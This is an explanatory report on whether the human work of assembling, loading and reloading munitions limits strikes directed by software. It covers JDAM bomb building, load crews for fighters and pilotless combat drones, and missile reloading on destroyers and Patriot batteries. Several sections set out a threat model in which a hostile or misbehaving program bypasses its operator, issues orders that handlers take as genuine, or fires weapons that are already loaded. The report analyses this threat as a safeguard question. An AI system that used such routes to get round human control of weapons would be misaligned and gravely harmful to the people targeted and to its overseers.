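# Human handling, loading and custody of munitions as a barrier to software-directed strikes

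## What must people do before a weapon can be fired?

Armed forces store much of their ammunition in a state in which it can't be fired. Before a stored bomb or missile can reach a target, people called handlers have to take it out of storage, often assemble it, carry it to an aircraft, gun or ship, load it and remove its safety devices. Software has begun to take over part of the work of choosing targets and giving the command to fire, which raises the fairly new question of whether the need for handlers acts as a barrier to strikes directed by software.

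In the summer of 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American jet, fired a missile for the first time. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), the missile was inert, the target existed only as data, and a human operator ordered the shot. In a software-directed strike, a program rather than a person selects the target or gives the command to fire.

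The claim examined here is that controlling the software is not enough to fire a weapon that nobody has loaded. This applies both to an intruder in a military network and to a program that acts against the wishes of the people who run it. The claim is almost self-evident, since a bomb in a storehouse cannot fall from an aircraft. It is much less clear how much protection this gives, which depends on how many weapons are already loaded, how far machines have replaced the people who load them, and what those people do when they receive a wrong order.

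A munition is a complete item of ammunition, such as a bomb, shell, missile or explosive drone. Its warhead is the part that explodes, which a force may store apart from the missile that carries it. The launcher is the aircraft, gun, silo, tube or container that the munition leaves from. Loading means putting the munition on or into its launcher. Arming means removing the safety devices that keep the munition from working, partly by hand before launch and partly inside the weapon after launch. Custody is physical possession of a weapon and responsibility for it. The unit with custody does not have to be the unit that fires the weapon.

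A weapon that is already loaded and ready to fire needs no further work from handlers, so the need for handling and loading does not stop software from firing it. Many warships carry missiles this way in a vertical launching system, a block of cells built into the deck, each holding a ready-to-fire canister. A one-way attack drone, an uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive and is destroyed when it hits its target, can wait in its container in much the same way. Machines can also do some of the handlers' work. An autoloader moves ammunition from a store inside a vehicle or ship into the gun, and an automated magazine uses machines to move munitions. Some nuclear forces, by contrast, keep warheads de-mated, meaning apart from their missiles, so somebody has to fit the two together before a launch command can have its effect.

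### From store to strike

The GBU-38 is an ordinary guided bomb and a fair example of the middle ground. It is the 500-pound, GPS-guided version of the American military's Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM). Government Executive's *Birth of a Bomb* (2003) describes the idea behind JDAMs as bolting a tail kit with a computer and fins onto an old unguided bomb. It takes eight steps to get from the GBU-38's parts in storage to an explosion at the target.

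| Step | How it normally happens for a GBU-38 |
|---|---|
| Storage | By hand, with stock records in software |
| Issue | By hand, on a request that often arrives electronically |
| Assembly and fuzing | By hand, with a conveyor to carry the weight |
| Transport | By trailer, with people in charge of it |
| Loading | By hand, with lifting equipment |
| Removal of safety pins | By hand |
| Launch command | A person decides; software and electrical signals do the rest |
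| Arming after release | By mechanisms and electronics inside the bomb |

In the American system, the process starts with a request, usually an air tasking order (the document that assigns missions to aircraft) or a flying schedule. The Department of the Air Force's manual, *Munitions Management* (2024), prescribes the same sequence in peace and war. A control office ranks the requests and checks what is in stock, looking first for bombs that crews have already built. If there are too few, handlers take parts out of storage, inspect them and assemble more. At each stage somebody logs the movement in a database, preferably by scanning a label, but changing a database entry does not move the bomb itself.

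Outsiders tend not to know about the assembly step. Law's *How to build a bomb* describes an American team building GBU-38s. One group lifts the bomb body (the warhead) onto a trolley. Others fit the nose piece and the fuzes, the devices that set off the explosive. The bomb then slides along a rail to the people who attach the fins and guidance unit, and a supervisor inspects it before it goes onto a trailer for the flightline. The rail saves the team from carrying the bomb, but people still fit every part. Fuzing a larger JDAM is also manual work. U.S. Air Forces Central describes two visiting leaders learning to pull the fuze wiring through the bomb and lock it in place.

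Law's account is undated, but reports from 2025 and 2026 show little sign that the work has become more automated. King (2026), in *Team Eglin bomb Build*, photographed a team assembling a JDAM at a maintenance competition in May 2026. A year earlier, about 248 people took part in an exercise that produced more than 1,200 munitions, including GBU-38s. Ransum (2025), describing that exercise in *Minot AFB marks historic 1st during Combat Ammunition Production Exercise*, mentions the same kind of conveyor and no greater automation. Load crews then had to put the bombs onto two bombers, one at a time.

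Loading is a separate trade with its own crews. Haynes's *Bombs on target* describes a three-person crew in which one member supervises, another looks after the tools and the third brings the munitions to the aircraft. The bombs weigh from 500 to 2,000 pounds, too much to lift by hand, as a loader points out in Task & Purpose's *How airmen perform the fine art of arming F-16 fighter jets*, so the crew uses lifting equipment. The crew also tests the equipment and checks the configuration, and the same trade maintains the onboard computer through which the aircraft communicates with GPS-guided bombs. If that link fails, software in the cockpit cannot send the bomb its target, and a person has to trace the fault through the wiring.

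Shortly before take-off, ground crew pull the remaining safety pins. This is generally the last thing anyone does by hand to a weapon on an aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Armament Systems Management* (2025) requires each base to write its own procedures for aircraft loaded with explosives, covering parking, launch and, where applicable, the end of the runway.

The remaining steps are electrical. In a crewed fighter, the pilot commands the release, and a signal sets off a small explosive device that pushes the bomb clear of the aircraft. The YFQ-44A test indicates how much of this work software can already do. By Anduril's account in The War Zone's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026), the company's program took in the target's track and an operator then tasked the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative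 Combat Aircraft program* says that the decision to release a weapon rests only with a human operator. It also praises the aircraft's ability to run the firing sequence on its own, within limits a pilot has set.

Those two statements are compatible, but the launch operator and the bomb builder on the assembly line are there for different reasons. Policy requires a person to decide at the launch step, while the builder is needed to attach the tail kit to the bomb. A government could remove the operator by changing a rule and some code, but it would need new machinery to remove the builder.

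In the last step, the bomb's fuze finishes arming without human action shortly after the bomb separates from the aircraft. The delay keeps an early explosion away from the aircraft.

### Labour and judgement

Handlers could block a software-directed strike in two ways. First, the weapon is not ready until they have done their work, so the strike cannot go ahead if they are absent or nobody has asked them to prepare it, even if they do not understand what is going on. Second, they could use their judgement to stop a wrong order, but only if they can recognise it and are willing and able to refuse it.

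Preparing munitions takes labour that is hard to replace at short notice. Under the U.S. Air Force manual, only certified crews may load or unload munitions, apart from a few tasks that have separate qualifications. An older U.S. Air Force account, *Ammo airmen build munitions for war*, reports that eight people need about two hours to build a dozen JDAMs. The Department of the Air Force's *Munitions and Missile Maintenance Management* (2024) caps continuous duty at 12 hours, or 16 with a senior commander's approval, followed by at least eight hours of rest. A commander can override such a limit in an emergency, but crews will still tire. Software directing a strike that required several hundred bombs by the next morning would therefore depend on a great many people coming to work.

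Staff judgement looks like a much weaker barrier, at least on paper. In peacetime, the control office must confirm that the unit asking for munitions has an approved allocation. In wartime that check no longer applies, and under the Department of the Air Force's munitions manual only available stock and safety limit a request. The manual also warns units against delaying requests with unnecessary controls. Staff do check the credentials of outside customers who collect munitions, but this doesn't establish what the weapon is for.

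Handlers also do not normally learn enough about an attack to assess it. In Haynes's account, the theatre commander's requirements determine the load, and a coordinator relays them to the crew. Crews loading bombers may know even less. According to an account from Air Forces Southern, most bomber missions use a standard mix of bombs so that ground commanders can call on the aircraft quickly. The target may not have been chosen when the crew loads that mix, so the crew would have no specific target to object to.

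Munitions crews train to absorb abrupt orders, so an odd or abrupt order may not raise suspicion. UK Defence Journal quotes a sergeant on a recent exercise in which a munitions unit had to turn a "massive" tasking order into a workable plan while evaluators introduced unexpected changes every day. The sergeant counted the crews' quick adaptation as a success. This is weak evidence about whether crews would refuse an order, because the exercise tested speed, but it suggests that the institution rewards adapting quickly.

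Handlers constantly judge whether munitions are safe and in working order. *One missile, many hands* (Moehlman, 2026) reports that inspectors in one unit make sure each missile is properly assembled, inspected and documented before it reaches an aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation* (2022) exists to manage the risks of explosives. An inspector working to these standards will stop a bomb with a damaged fuze, but the checks don't cover whether a bomb is meant for the wrong city.

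Handlers could still notice some wrong orders. Almost anyone on the flightline would be puzzled to see live bombs loaded onto aircraft in peacetime with no exercise scheduled, and the allocation check gives them a formal reason to ask. American rules also require units to get headquarters approval before releasing war reserves in peacetime, with an exception for the authority of senior combatant commanders. Handlers are therefore probably most likely to catch a wrong order when it is grossly unusual and comes in peacetime, because in a war live loads leave every few hours and a wrong order looks like all the others.

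### Locks on the launch command

Launch keys, codes and electronic locks, best known from nuclear forces, are a different kind of safeguard. They block the command to fire or stop the weapon from responding to it, but they do not affect its physical preparation. A locked missile in its silo may be fully assembled and fuelled, lacking only permission to launch, whereas a GBU-38 bomb in storage still needs its tail fitted.

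The American military administers loading and unlocking separately. The U.S. Air Force's armament manual covers loading both nuclear and conventional weapons, but it refers readers to other rulebooks for nuclear accountability and for the Command Disable System, which concerns making weapons unusable on command. This division of paperwork is weak evidence of how the safeguards work, but it is consistent with the fact that crews can finish loading a weapon while it remains locked, and that unlocking a weapon does not load it.

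An electronic lock opens when it receives the right code, whatever the sender's reasons. This works well against an outsider who lacks the code, but badly if the command software is untrustworthy, because valid commands may come from that same software. A key that a person has to turn is better in this respect because the person can decline, but an officer at a console may know little beyond what it displays.

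A message cannot bolt a tail kit to a bomb body, so the need for human labour remains a barrier even if every code in the system has leaked. But handlers follow orders, and many of those orders reach them through software. A program that cannot load a bomb might therefore get people to load one by sending an order they believe is genuine. Their work would then be part of the attack, and only human judgement could stop it.

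A hostile program that controls only one aircraft's weapons computer may be able to release two GBU-38 bombs if they are already under the wings with their safety pins removed. It then has no more bombs to release until a crew brings them out on a trailer and loads them. The crew may well do this if the program also controls the system that issues the tasking orders.

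## How are combat aircraft armed, and have machines taken over any of it?

At an air base, an airman called the weapons expediter links the handlers who build the bombs with the crews who load them. Under the U.S. Air Force armament manual, the expediter arranges munitions deliveries and removals, stays on the flightline while crews load, and inspects at least a quarter of the aircraft with conventional loads before they fly.

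A load crew has three people for an F-16, an F-35 or any of the other main American fighters, and four for a B-1, B-2 or B-52 bomber. The fourth person drives the bomb lift truck. In a fighter crew, the person who prepares the munitions also drives the truck. A load crew chief may normally supervise only one aircraft at a time, so a squadron with four crews on shift can normally load only four aircraft at once, even if more bombs are waiting on trailers.

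The truck takes the weight, but people do the fine positioning. USAFE, the American air command in Europe, describes munitions airmen using a ladder to make the last small adjustments. The crew also fits the explosive release cartridges, if the rack uses them, and then checks the loaded aircraft. During this work, nobody else may enter the cockpit or switch on the aircraft's power without the chief's approval. This safety rule also means that a person on the ground decides when the aircraft's electronics come on.

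Two crews can load one bomber at once, which puts eight people around the aircraft. The manual calls this dual loading and treats it as the main way to load a bomber quickly. Nobody may refuel the bomber during dual loading, because the aircraft can settle as the fuel goes in.

New weapons create new manual work. In November 2022, two U.S. Air Force airmen prepared a B-52's ejector rack for loading tests. Their crew was validating each step of the loading procedure for the service's first hypersonic weapon before ordinary crews could learn it.

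### Certification and the last steps

Load crews need a lot of practice. Under the manual, a new member spends the first six months learning the trade and the next six gradually coming to understand the whole crew's work. At least two examiners certify a fighter or bomber crew, and each member qualifies for one position. Examiners test the crew every 90 days on a load that mixes types of munition. Within the same 90 days, each member must load every munition on their certificate at least once. An unsafe act means a fail, as do more than three departures from the technical instructions on a simple load. If the crew runs over time, the chief can fail too. A crew that misses its quarterly test may not load the munitions it is certified for until it has taken one.

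Crews also train on a limited set of munitions. A unit's list may name no more than 15 primary munitions for each type of aircraft, plus a shorter list of supporting ones. An order for a weapon outside the list would probably cause delay and questions, because nobody on the flightline would have a current certificate for it.

These rules can be relaxed in an emergency. A unit can postpone the tests for up to seven months while a crew is deployed or in a real operation. A senior maintenance commander can also let uncertified people load live conventional munitions if two examiners directly supervise them. The manual gives no such exception for nuclear weapons. An air force at war could therefore use more loaders than the normal rules allow, and a lapsed certificate does not physically stop anyone from loading a bomb.

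A loaded aircraft can wait, and the loading checklist has separate steps for a delayed flight or an alert. Under the manual, qualified people from other maintenance trades may do the last steps before take-off, including removing the safety pins. A base short of load crews could therefore still send off the aircraft it had already loaded, so specialist labour is needed much less at the end of the process than at the beginning.

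### How long loading takes

Published loading times are incomplete. The Air Force keeps its standard loading time for each munition on an internal site. The manual instructs units not to use these times to work out how fast they could ready a force, because crews meet them under controlled conditions.

Most of the published figures are for the F-35. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Maintainers Reload and Refuel a 'Hot' F-35A for the First Time* and Givens's *Guard and Reserve Test Center Leads F-35 Combat Operations Testing* both put the normal time to prepare one for another sortie at around three hours. A wing weapons manager puts it at over an hour in Staheli's (2025) *419th Fighter Wing certifies Air Force Reserve's first F-35 hot integrated combat turns*. These figures probably include different amounts of maintenance, and none of them shows how long the load crew spends on the weapons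 alone.

All three describe an effort to cut turnaround time to under 25 minutes. In a "hot integrated combat turn", one team refuels the aircraft while the load crew arms it, with an engine still running. Maintainers first did this with an F-35 in January 2025. DVIDS (2025), the American military's media service, reports that a fighter wing did it with live munitions in May and met the 25-minute goal.

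The crews in these trials saved time by doing two tasks at once instead of one after the other, and no machine took over anyone's job. The change took practice, and one loader told Staheli that the team had rehearsed about eight hours a day for a week. The same aircraft can now return to the air within half an hour, but only if a trained crew is standing by with fuel and weapons.

### The labour behind one day's sorties

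To estimate roughly how many people support a day's flying, suppose that a squadron sends up 12 F-35s, each flies two sorties, and each sortie uses two JDAMs, for a total of 24 sorties and 48 bombs. Suppose also that handlers have built no bombs in advance.

The table's building rate, in batches of a dozen JDAMs, comes from the older Air Force account. The loading estimate is one hour per sortie for a three-person crew, which is between the published extremes. The figures for delivery and the final checks are guesses.

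| Task | Working | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Building 48 bombs | 4 batches × 8 people × 2 hours | 64 |
| Delivery to the aircraft | 24 sorties × 2 people × 30 minutes | 24 |
| Loading | 24 sorties × 3 people × 1 hour | 72 |
| Final checks and safety pins | 24 sorties × 2 people × 15 minutes | 12 |
| **Total** | | **172** |

This comes to about seven person-hours per sortie. The total depends most on loading time. It would fall to 130 person-hours if every load took 25 minutes and rise to 316 if each took three hours. The 316 figure is almost certainly too high, because a load crew doesn't work on the weapons for all of a three-hour turnaround.

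On 12-hour shifts, between 11 and 27 people could do all this if nobody ever had to wait. But aircraft tend to land in groups, and crews wait for them. If people spend half of each shift on these tasks, the squadron needs between 22 and 53 people, with about 29 in the central case. These figures exclude storage staff, inspectors, planners, fuel crews and mechanics.

The estimate also suggests that a commander can easily cut the work between an order and a strike by keeping a stock of assembled bombs, which requires no new technology. Starting the day with 48 finished bombs saves 64 person-hours, whereas cutting the time for each load from an hour to 25 minutes saves 42. Even with the bombs already assembled, 108 person-hours of delivery, loading and checking remain.

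### What machines have changed

Air bases have used machines to lift heavy munitions for decades. The MJ-1, a standard bomb lift truck, dates from the 1950s, according to Defence Blog. It is widely used, and a person drives it. Most recent projects would give that person better equipment.

The newest of them concerns the B-52. Green, in *AFGSC tests munition loader defense tech to upgrade B-52 operations*, traces it to 2025, when an undergraduate working with Air Force Global Strike Command (AFGSC), which runs the bombers, built digital models of the existing hydraulic loader. The resulting kit replaces a hand-turned wrench with a remote-controlled motor. Testers tried a prototype in July 2026 and concluded that it could save about 25 minutes on each loading, at a projected cost of less than $1,000 per kit. If all four crew members save that time, the kit could save up to 100 minutes of labour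 per loading. Green doesn't give the total loading time, so the share of the job saved is unclear. At the time of writing, the Air Force had not decided whether to field the kit, which would still leave people doing the loading.

Two new lift trucks are in development. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force to update ground support equipment* describes an electric loader for fighters, rated at 3,000 pounds. The operator walks around it with a remote control instead of driving from a seat. The robotics company Stratom is to build a prototype of another electric truck. Defence Blog calls this one "autonomy-ready", which presumably means it could take self-driving software later, but airmen operate the version that Stratom describes.

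Robotic arms would go further than this, and engineers have worked on them for about two decades. Inknowvation, a database of small-business research awards, lists a nine-jointed arm from around 2004 that loaded an F-22 and a B-1B only in simulation. In September 2021 a company brought a prototype robotic loader to a B-52 unit. According to DVIDS's *Forging the Air Force of tomorrow* (2021), the aim was to automate parts of the loading process and reduce the need for manpower. A longer DVIDS account adds a second motive, which was that the existing equipment used designs 50 to 60 years old and did not suit the newer, heavier hypersonic weapons. The company showed the prototype to the maintainers for feedback and expected to revise it.

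A different firm demonstrated an arm called the SuperJammer to a senior commander in December 2024, according to 2nd Bomb Wing's *Munitions Lift Modernization Demonstrations* (2024). In the next stage, described in a contract notice on FedOps, the firm fits the arm to a prototype lift truck and demonstrates it again.

These arms have moved from simulation to prototype in about twenty years, and none has entered service. One likely reason is that a flightline is harder for robots than a factory, since aircraft don't park in exactly the same spot each time and loads change between sorties. Progress in robotics since 2024 may make this less of an obstacle, but the SuperJammer contract is for a machine that lifts and positions a munition, which leaves the preparation, wiring and checking to the crew.

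Rearming an aircraft without people would usually mean refuelling it without people too. Researchers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base demonstrated part of the refuelling process on a mock-up of an F-35's fuel panel. Their robot located the panel with a camera and a laser range finder, opened it, attached a nozzle, then paused to simulate the flow of fuel.

Robots have advanced further in aircraft maintenance. *AFRL demos advanced robotics for aerospace manufacturing* (Alia-Novobilski) describes a successful demonstration of a 22,000-pound robot that the Air Force Research Laboratory expected to shorten work at repair depots. More recently, on 3 December 2026, two companies announced that the Air Force would field Digit, a 65-pound humanoid robot, at the Robins Air Force Base depot. *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections* (South, 2026) reports that Digit will join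 ground and aerial robots that began visual inspections there earlier in the year. An executive at one of the companies says that robots and software can shorten the inspection of a C-5 transport aircraft to hours or days, from four to six weeks.

This is inspection, not weapons handling. But the companies advertise Digit's ability to do detailed work with its hands, and pulling a safety pin takes far less strength than lifting a bomb. Humanoid robots might therefore take over some small jobs at the aircraft before any robot takes over the heavy ones, though this is speculation for now.

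### Aircraft without pilots still need load crews

The MQ-9 Reaper, a drone the U.S. Air Force has flown for many years, needs a load crew of three under the armament manual, the same number as a piloted F-16.

The newer Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), pilotless jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters, have the same dependence. The service is testing two designs. Anduril's YFQ-44A carries its missiles externally, while General Atomics' YFQ-42A has internal weapons bays (FlightGlobal, 2026). The manual's list of load crews doesn't include either type yet, but the year's exercises show roughly how people arm them.

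In April 2026 an experimental unit of ordinary airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, flew the YFQ-44A from a simulated forward base. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reports that an operator could use a rugged laptop to upload a mission plan, start the automatic taxi and take-off, and send the aircraft new orders in flight. Members of the unit loaded and unloaded the weapons, which the laptop could not do.

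Anduril says the exercise required only "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training, while a traditional drone needs many more. This is the manufacturer's account of about a week of flying with inert missiles, and its own technicians also worked on the aircraft. It is still plausible that these jets will need fewer people than a crewed fighter, because the Air Force has made this a goal. An official statement in *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials* (Rogoway and Altman, 2026) lists "lean sustainment" among the things a second exercise, in July, would test.

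Photographs in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) show airmen refuelling the YFQ-44A and loading an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile onto it at the July exercise. Air Force Materiel Command's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* (2026) also pictures several airmen preparing to load the missiles, and reports that the exercise gathered evidence for a smaller logistical footprint at remote bases. So the Air Force is trying to shrink the ground crew, but neither exercise replaced the loaders with a machine.

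On 30 November 2026, after the YFQ-44A's first live shot that summer, the Air Force announced that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay* (Rogoway, 2026) calls this a first for an aircraft of this kind. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the target was again digital. Earlier flights with inert missiles had tested the data link between aircraft and weapon and whether the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely.

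The YFQ-44A may later carry bombs. In September, Newdick (2026) reported in *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions* that the aircraft had undergone fit checks with air-to-ground munitions. These checks establish whether a weapon physically fits the aircraft. If the production aircraft carry guided bombs that arrive in parts, they will need people to assemble the bombs as well as a crew to load them.

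The absence of a pilot also matters to the barrier because a pilot can refuse an absurd order at any time up to the moment of release. On a pilotless jet, that judgement belongs to an operator who is somewhere else and sees the situation through software. The U.S. Air Force's promise of human control over release, which its *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* restates for the testing phase, depends on that operator. If hostile software bypassed the operator, the ground crew would be the last people to handle the aircraft, and their part ends before take-off. After the missiles are loaded and the pins are out, the remaining steps are taxi, take-off, flight and firing, and software has now done all of these under human command.

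The aircraft are not yet in operational service. Two of each type left on 3 December 2026 for their first large exercise with crewed fighters, according to *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). The Air Force has ordered both types into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. If each one needed three people for an hour, arming 500 aircraft once would take 1,500 person-hours, or 125 people working a 12-hour shift. If Anduril is right about small ground crews, the work could require far fewer people, which would save money but also leave fewer people to notice if something was wrong.

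## Which weapons are already loaded, and who reloads them?

Most combat aircraft carry no live weapons until a crew loads them for a mission. Navies and air-defence units load their missiles in advance, because a stored missile is useless against an attack that arrives in minutes. Those missiles may stand ready for weeks or months. The handlers can't hold back the first salvo because they finish their work before the launch command arrives, but they can limit the second because somebody has to refill the launchers. Some nuclear missiles and container-launched drones also stand ready, though under different rules and with different machinery.

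### Missiles that wait in a ship's deck

The Mk 41, an American vertical launching system, is on about 180 ships in 13 navies, according to U.S. Naval Institute's *Vertical Launch Systems Evolve*. Its missiles arrive in canisters, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems (2011), describes as sealed containers for storage, transport and launch. Handlers lower the canister into a cell and prepare the cell for firing, without the on-board assembly that a GBU-38 requires. Electronic equipment on each block of eight cells then monitors the missiles and helps to launch them, according to FAS's *Mk 41 VLS*.

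A missile that a destroyer's crew never fires could stay in its cell, ready to launch, for an entire deployment. ClearanceJobs' *From the Indo Pacific to the Red Sea* (2026) reports that two American destroyers came home in August 2026 after long deployments, one lasting about nine months.

A ship may carry more missiles than it has launch cells, because four small air-defence missiles can share one cell. Many of a ship's missiles are meant for aircraft, other missiles or submarines. A hostile program that controlled a destroyer with 96 full cells would therefore have many weapons to fire, but only some would suit an attack on land.

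The 2026 American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, gives some idea of how much fighting a fleet can do with what it has already loaded. Park's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired* cites a report that ships and submarines fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first four weeks. It estimates that this equals about half of the available launchers in the region, so the launchers had room for all 850 before the campaign began. The count doesn't show how many ships returned to port to reload during those weeks, but it suggests that a fleet could fight much of a month-long campaign without help from handlers.

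An official photograph from 5 March shows 43 tally marks for Tomahawks and nine for interceptors on the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner, according to the blog post *$2.5 billion per hull, grease pencil not included* (Last Stand on Zombie Island, 2026). If each mark stands for one missile from its own cell, and the ship had not reloaded, up to 44 of its 96 cells were still full. Tally marks are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the broader evidence.

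### Air-defence batteries, rocket launchers and alert aircraft

On land, the American Patriot air-defence system works in much the same way on a smaller scale. Each launcher holds four of the larger missiles or up to 16 of the smaller PAC-3s, ready to fire, according to MilitarySpot. The larger missiles, too, are launched from the containers they are shipped in.

Patriot is unusual because its reload crew size and reload time are both public. Espitia's *Two Patriot crews take top honors in reload competition* describes a team of five, including a crane operator, a safety observer and two soldiers on the ropes that steady the load. A battery commander told U.S. Air Forces Central that a crew has 60 minutes to reload one launcher fully, using either a crane or a forklift. In another U.S. Air Forces Central report, a crew loaded four canisters in 53 minutes. These crews must renew their certification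 every 180 days, whereas some aircraft loaders are tested every 90.

Rocket artillery carries less and reloads faster. The American HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher, holds one pod of six guided rockets. Its crew of three can swap an empty pod for a full one in minutes, using a hoist built into the truck. After firing all six rockets, the launcher cannot fire again until other soldiers bring a full pod forward.

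Some air forces also keep a few fighters armed around the clock to intercept unknown aircraft. Each usually carries a handful of air-to-air missiles. A crewed fighter still needs its pilot, and often ground crew to pull the last safety pins. The number of aircraft on armed alert is often secret, but they are a small part of most air forces. Once they have fired their missiles, they need a load crew to rearm them, like any other fighter.

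### A simple model

A short formula captures what these weapons have in common:

**Shots available by time t = S + (r × T)**

S is the number of munitions already loaded, r is the number that handlers can load per hour, and T is the number of hours they have spent reloading by time t. The formula gives the number of shots a force could have fired by then, assuming the force fires its loaded weapons to make room for new ones. If the handlers stop work, r falls to zero and only S remains.

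If a Patriot launcher starts with four of the larger missiles and its crew can load four more each hour, it could have fired 16 missiles after three hours of reloading, compared with four without the crew. The crew therefore controls three quarters of the total, and its share grows with every further hour of reloading.

For a full destroyer, S is 96 if each cell holds one missile, and r is low, so handlers need days to load as many missiles as the ship started with. A program that could fire weapons but could not get anyone to reload them would be much more dangerous on a destroyer than on a rocket launcher, even if both had equally good safeguards on the launch command.

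The model omits two limits on reloading that matter a great deal for warships. Reloading can't begin until the launcher and the new munitions are in the same place, so T is often much shorter than the elapsed time. Reloading is also limited by the number of missiles that have been built.

### Refilling a destroyer in port

Loading one missile launch cell at a pier can take up to half an hour, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Holds First TRAM At-Sea VLS Loading Test* (2024). An Arleigh Burke-class destroyer, the US Navy's main surface warship, has up to 96 cells, so refilling them one at a time, at two an hour, would take about 48 hours. If the ship starts with all 96 loaded, T hours of reloading bring the total number of loaded cells it can fire from to 96 + 2T, up to one complete refill.

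The work is slow partly because the crane has to hold each canister upright while slowly lowering the explosives into the ship (Eckstein, 2023, *US Navy prioritizes 'game-changing' rearming capability for ships*). Handlers do much of the rest by hand, removing the used canisters, fitting seals around the new ones and setting up the system that carries exhaust gas away from the cell. A training chief from a Navy cargo-handling battalion told Maritime Reporter (2025) that setting up the gas system is very laborious and that a standard loading takes ten hours. A large one takes about two days, which is consistent with the 48-hour estimate. At half an hour per cell, ten hours is enough for only 20 cells, so a typical visit probably reloads only some of the ship's cells.

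The voyage can take much longer than the loading. TWZ's *Navy’s Unwanted Sea Base Ship Will Test At-Sea Rearming Of Warships* reports that American ships fighting in the Red Sea had to leave for up to two weeks to rearm. Carlos Del Toro, then Secretary of the Navy, gave the same figure in TWZ's *Navy Warships Have To Leave Red Sea Fight For Weeks To Reload* and argued that the Navy could not spare ships for that long. A destroyer that fires all 96 missiles and returns two weeks later with 96 more has reloaded at an average rate of one missile every three and a half hours, about a seventh of the rate at the pier.

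Park puts existing Tomahawk stocks in the low 3,000s and expected deliveries for fiscal year 2026 at 110. At that pace, replacing the 850 that the Navy fired in four weeks would take nearly eight years. *Fleet at Risk as Navy Struggles to Refill Missile Stores* (2025) reports that each missile takes up to two years to build.

The Navy is trying to speed this up. It requested 785 Tomahawks in its 2027 budget, 730 more than the year before, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Requests Major Strike Weapons Package in Budget Request* (2026). In October it also awarded a $24.4 billion deal for SM-6 interceptors. *US Navy awards RTX's Raytheon $24.4B for SM-6 missiles amid stockpile concerns* (Stone, 2026) links the deal to stockpiles run down by fighting in the Middle East. But missiles arrive years after they are ordered, so in a long war, production may limit later salvoes more than handling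 does.

None of the accounts of ship reloading gives the size of the team. The battalion whose training chief spoke to Maritime Reporter has 345 officers and sailors, but they also unload ordinary cargo and run fuel points, so only some of them would work on any one ship. The Patriot crew of five is a reasonable lower limit for a single shift, because a destroyer needs the same crane and rope work as well as people to prepare the cells. With two such shifts alternating for 48 hours, the minimum would be ten people and 240 person-hours, or 2.5 person-hours per missile. The actual figures are probably several times higher, because the ship's own crew also takes part and dock workers often help.

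Reloading teams can travel to ships overseas. Buliavac (2025) reports that Navy cargo handlers did four reloads in Europe within 12 months, one of them alongside British defence civilians (*NCHB 5 Executes First-Ever VLS Reload at U.K. Site*). Crews also seem to get faster with practice. Navy officials told Fabey that crews had become quicker at rearming ships at forward piers during the Red Sea fighting, though they gave no times (*US Navy focuses on faster rearming of surface ships*).

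### Attempts to reload at sea

The US Navy once expected its ships to reload themselves, and early versions of the Mk 41 launcher included a folding crane to do it. The crane proved impractical and sometimes dangerous, especially with the heavy Tomahawk canisters. The Navy began removing the cranes, according to DSIAC's *A Promising Future for US Navy*. Interest in reloading at sea returned as the Navy prepared for a possible war with China in the western Pacific, where friendly ports would be far away or under attack. In a 2022 harbour trial, sailors guided training rounds into a destroyer's cells from a ship alongside.

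The best-known test took place on 11 October 2024. The cruiser USS Chosin and a supply ship steamed side by side in the open ocean, joined by cables, and the supply ship sent across one missile canister. Sailors then used a hydraulic device, the Transferrable Reload At-sea Method (TRAM), to move the canister along rails on top of the launcher, tilt it upright and lower it into a cell (McMahon, 2024, *Navy Demonstrates First At-sea Reloading of Vertical Launching System*).

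The canister was empty. The test showed that the method can cope with the motion of two ships, which had been a large part of the difficulty with the old cranes. The Navy did not disclose how long the loading took or explain what a crew would do with used canisters. TRAM supplies the lifting power, and people do the rest. Civilian mariners on the supply ship attached the canister to a trolley, and sailors on the cruiser received it and worked the device. NAVSEA's *Warfare Center Collaboration leads to the Navy’s First At-sea Reloading* (2024) says that Navy cargo handlers helped write the procedures and that a full version would take a few more years to develop.

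In July 2025 the Navy tried a different approach, anchoring a crane ship alongside the destroyer USS Farragut and passing missile canisters to the forward and aft cells at the same time (Hernandez, *NAVELSG Supports High-End Combat Logistics During Large Scale Exercise 2025*, 2025). The forward team used an ordinary crane lift, while the aft team used a new frame that fits over the cells and takes two canisters at once (Naval News, *U.S. Navy Tests At-Sea VLS Reloading During Command Drills*, 2025). This could save a lot of time, though again the Navy published no figures. The conditions were also easier than Chosin's, since an anchored ship moves much less than one under way.

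Reloading by the Farragut method takes at least as many kinds of worker as reloading at a pier. Navy crane operators and cargo handlers moved the canisters, and a civilian company operates the crane ship. Members of a merchant officers' union fill all of the ship's licensed posts, according to American Maritime Officers' *AMO Completes Historic First With Missile Reload at Sea* (2025). Ten days later, another destroyer, USS Higgins, simulated reloading a single missile at anchor. An ordnance officer credited the ship's crew, shore teams and technical experts, according to Hale's *USS Higgins Completes Expeditionary Missile Reload Simulation At Sea* (2025).

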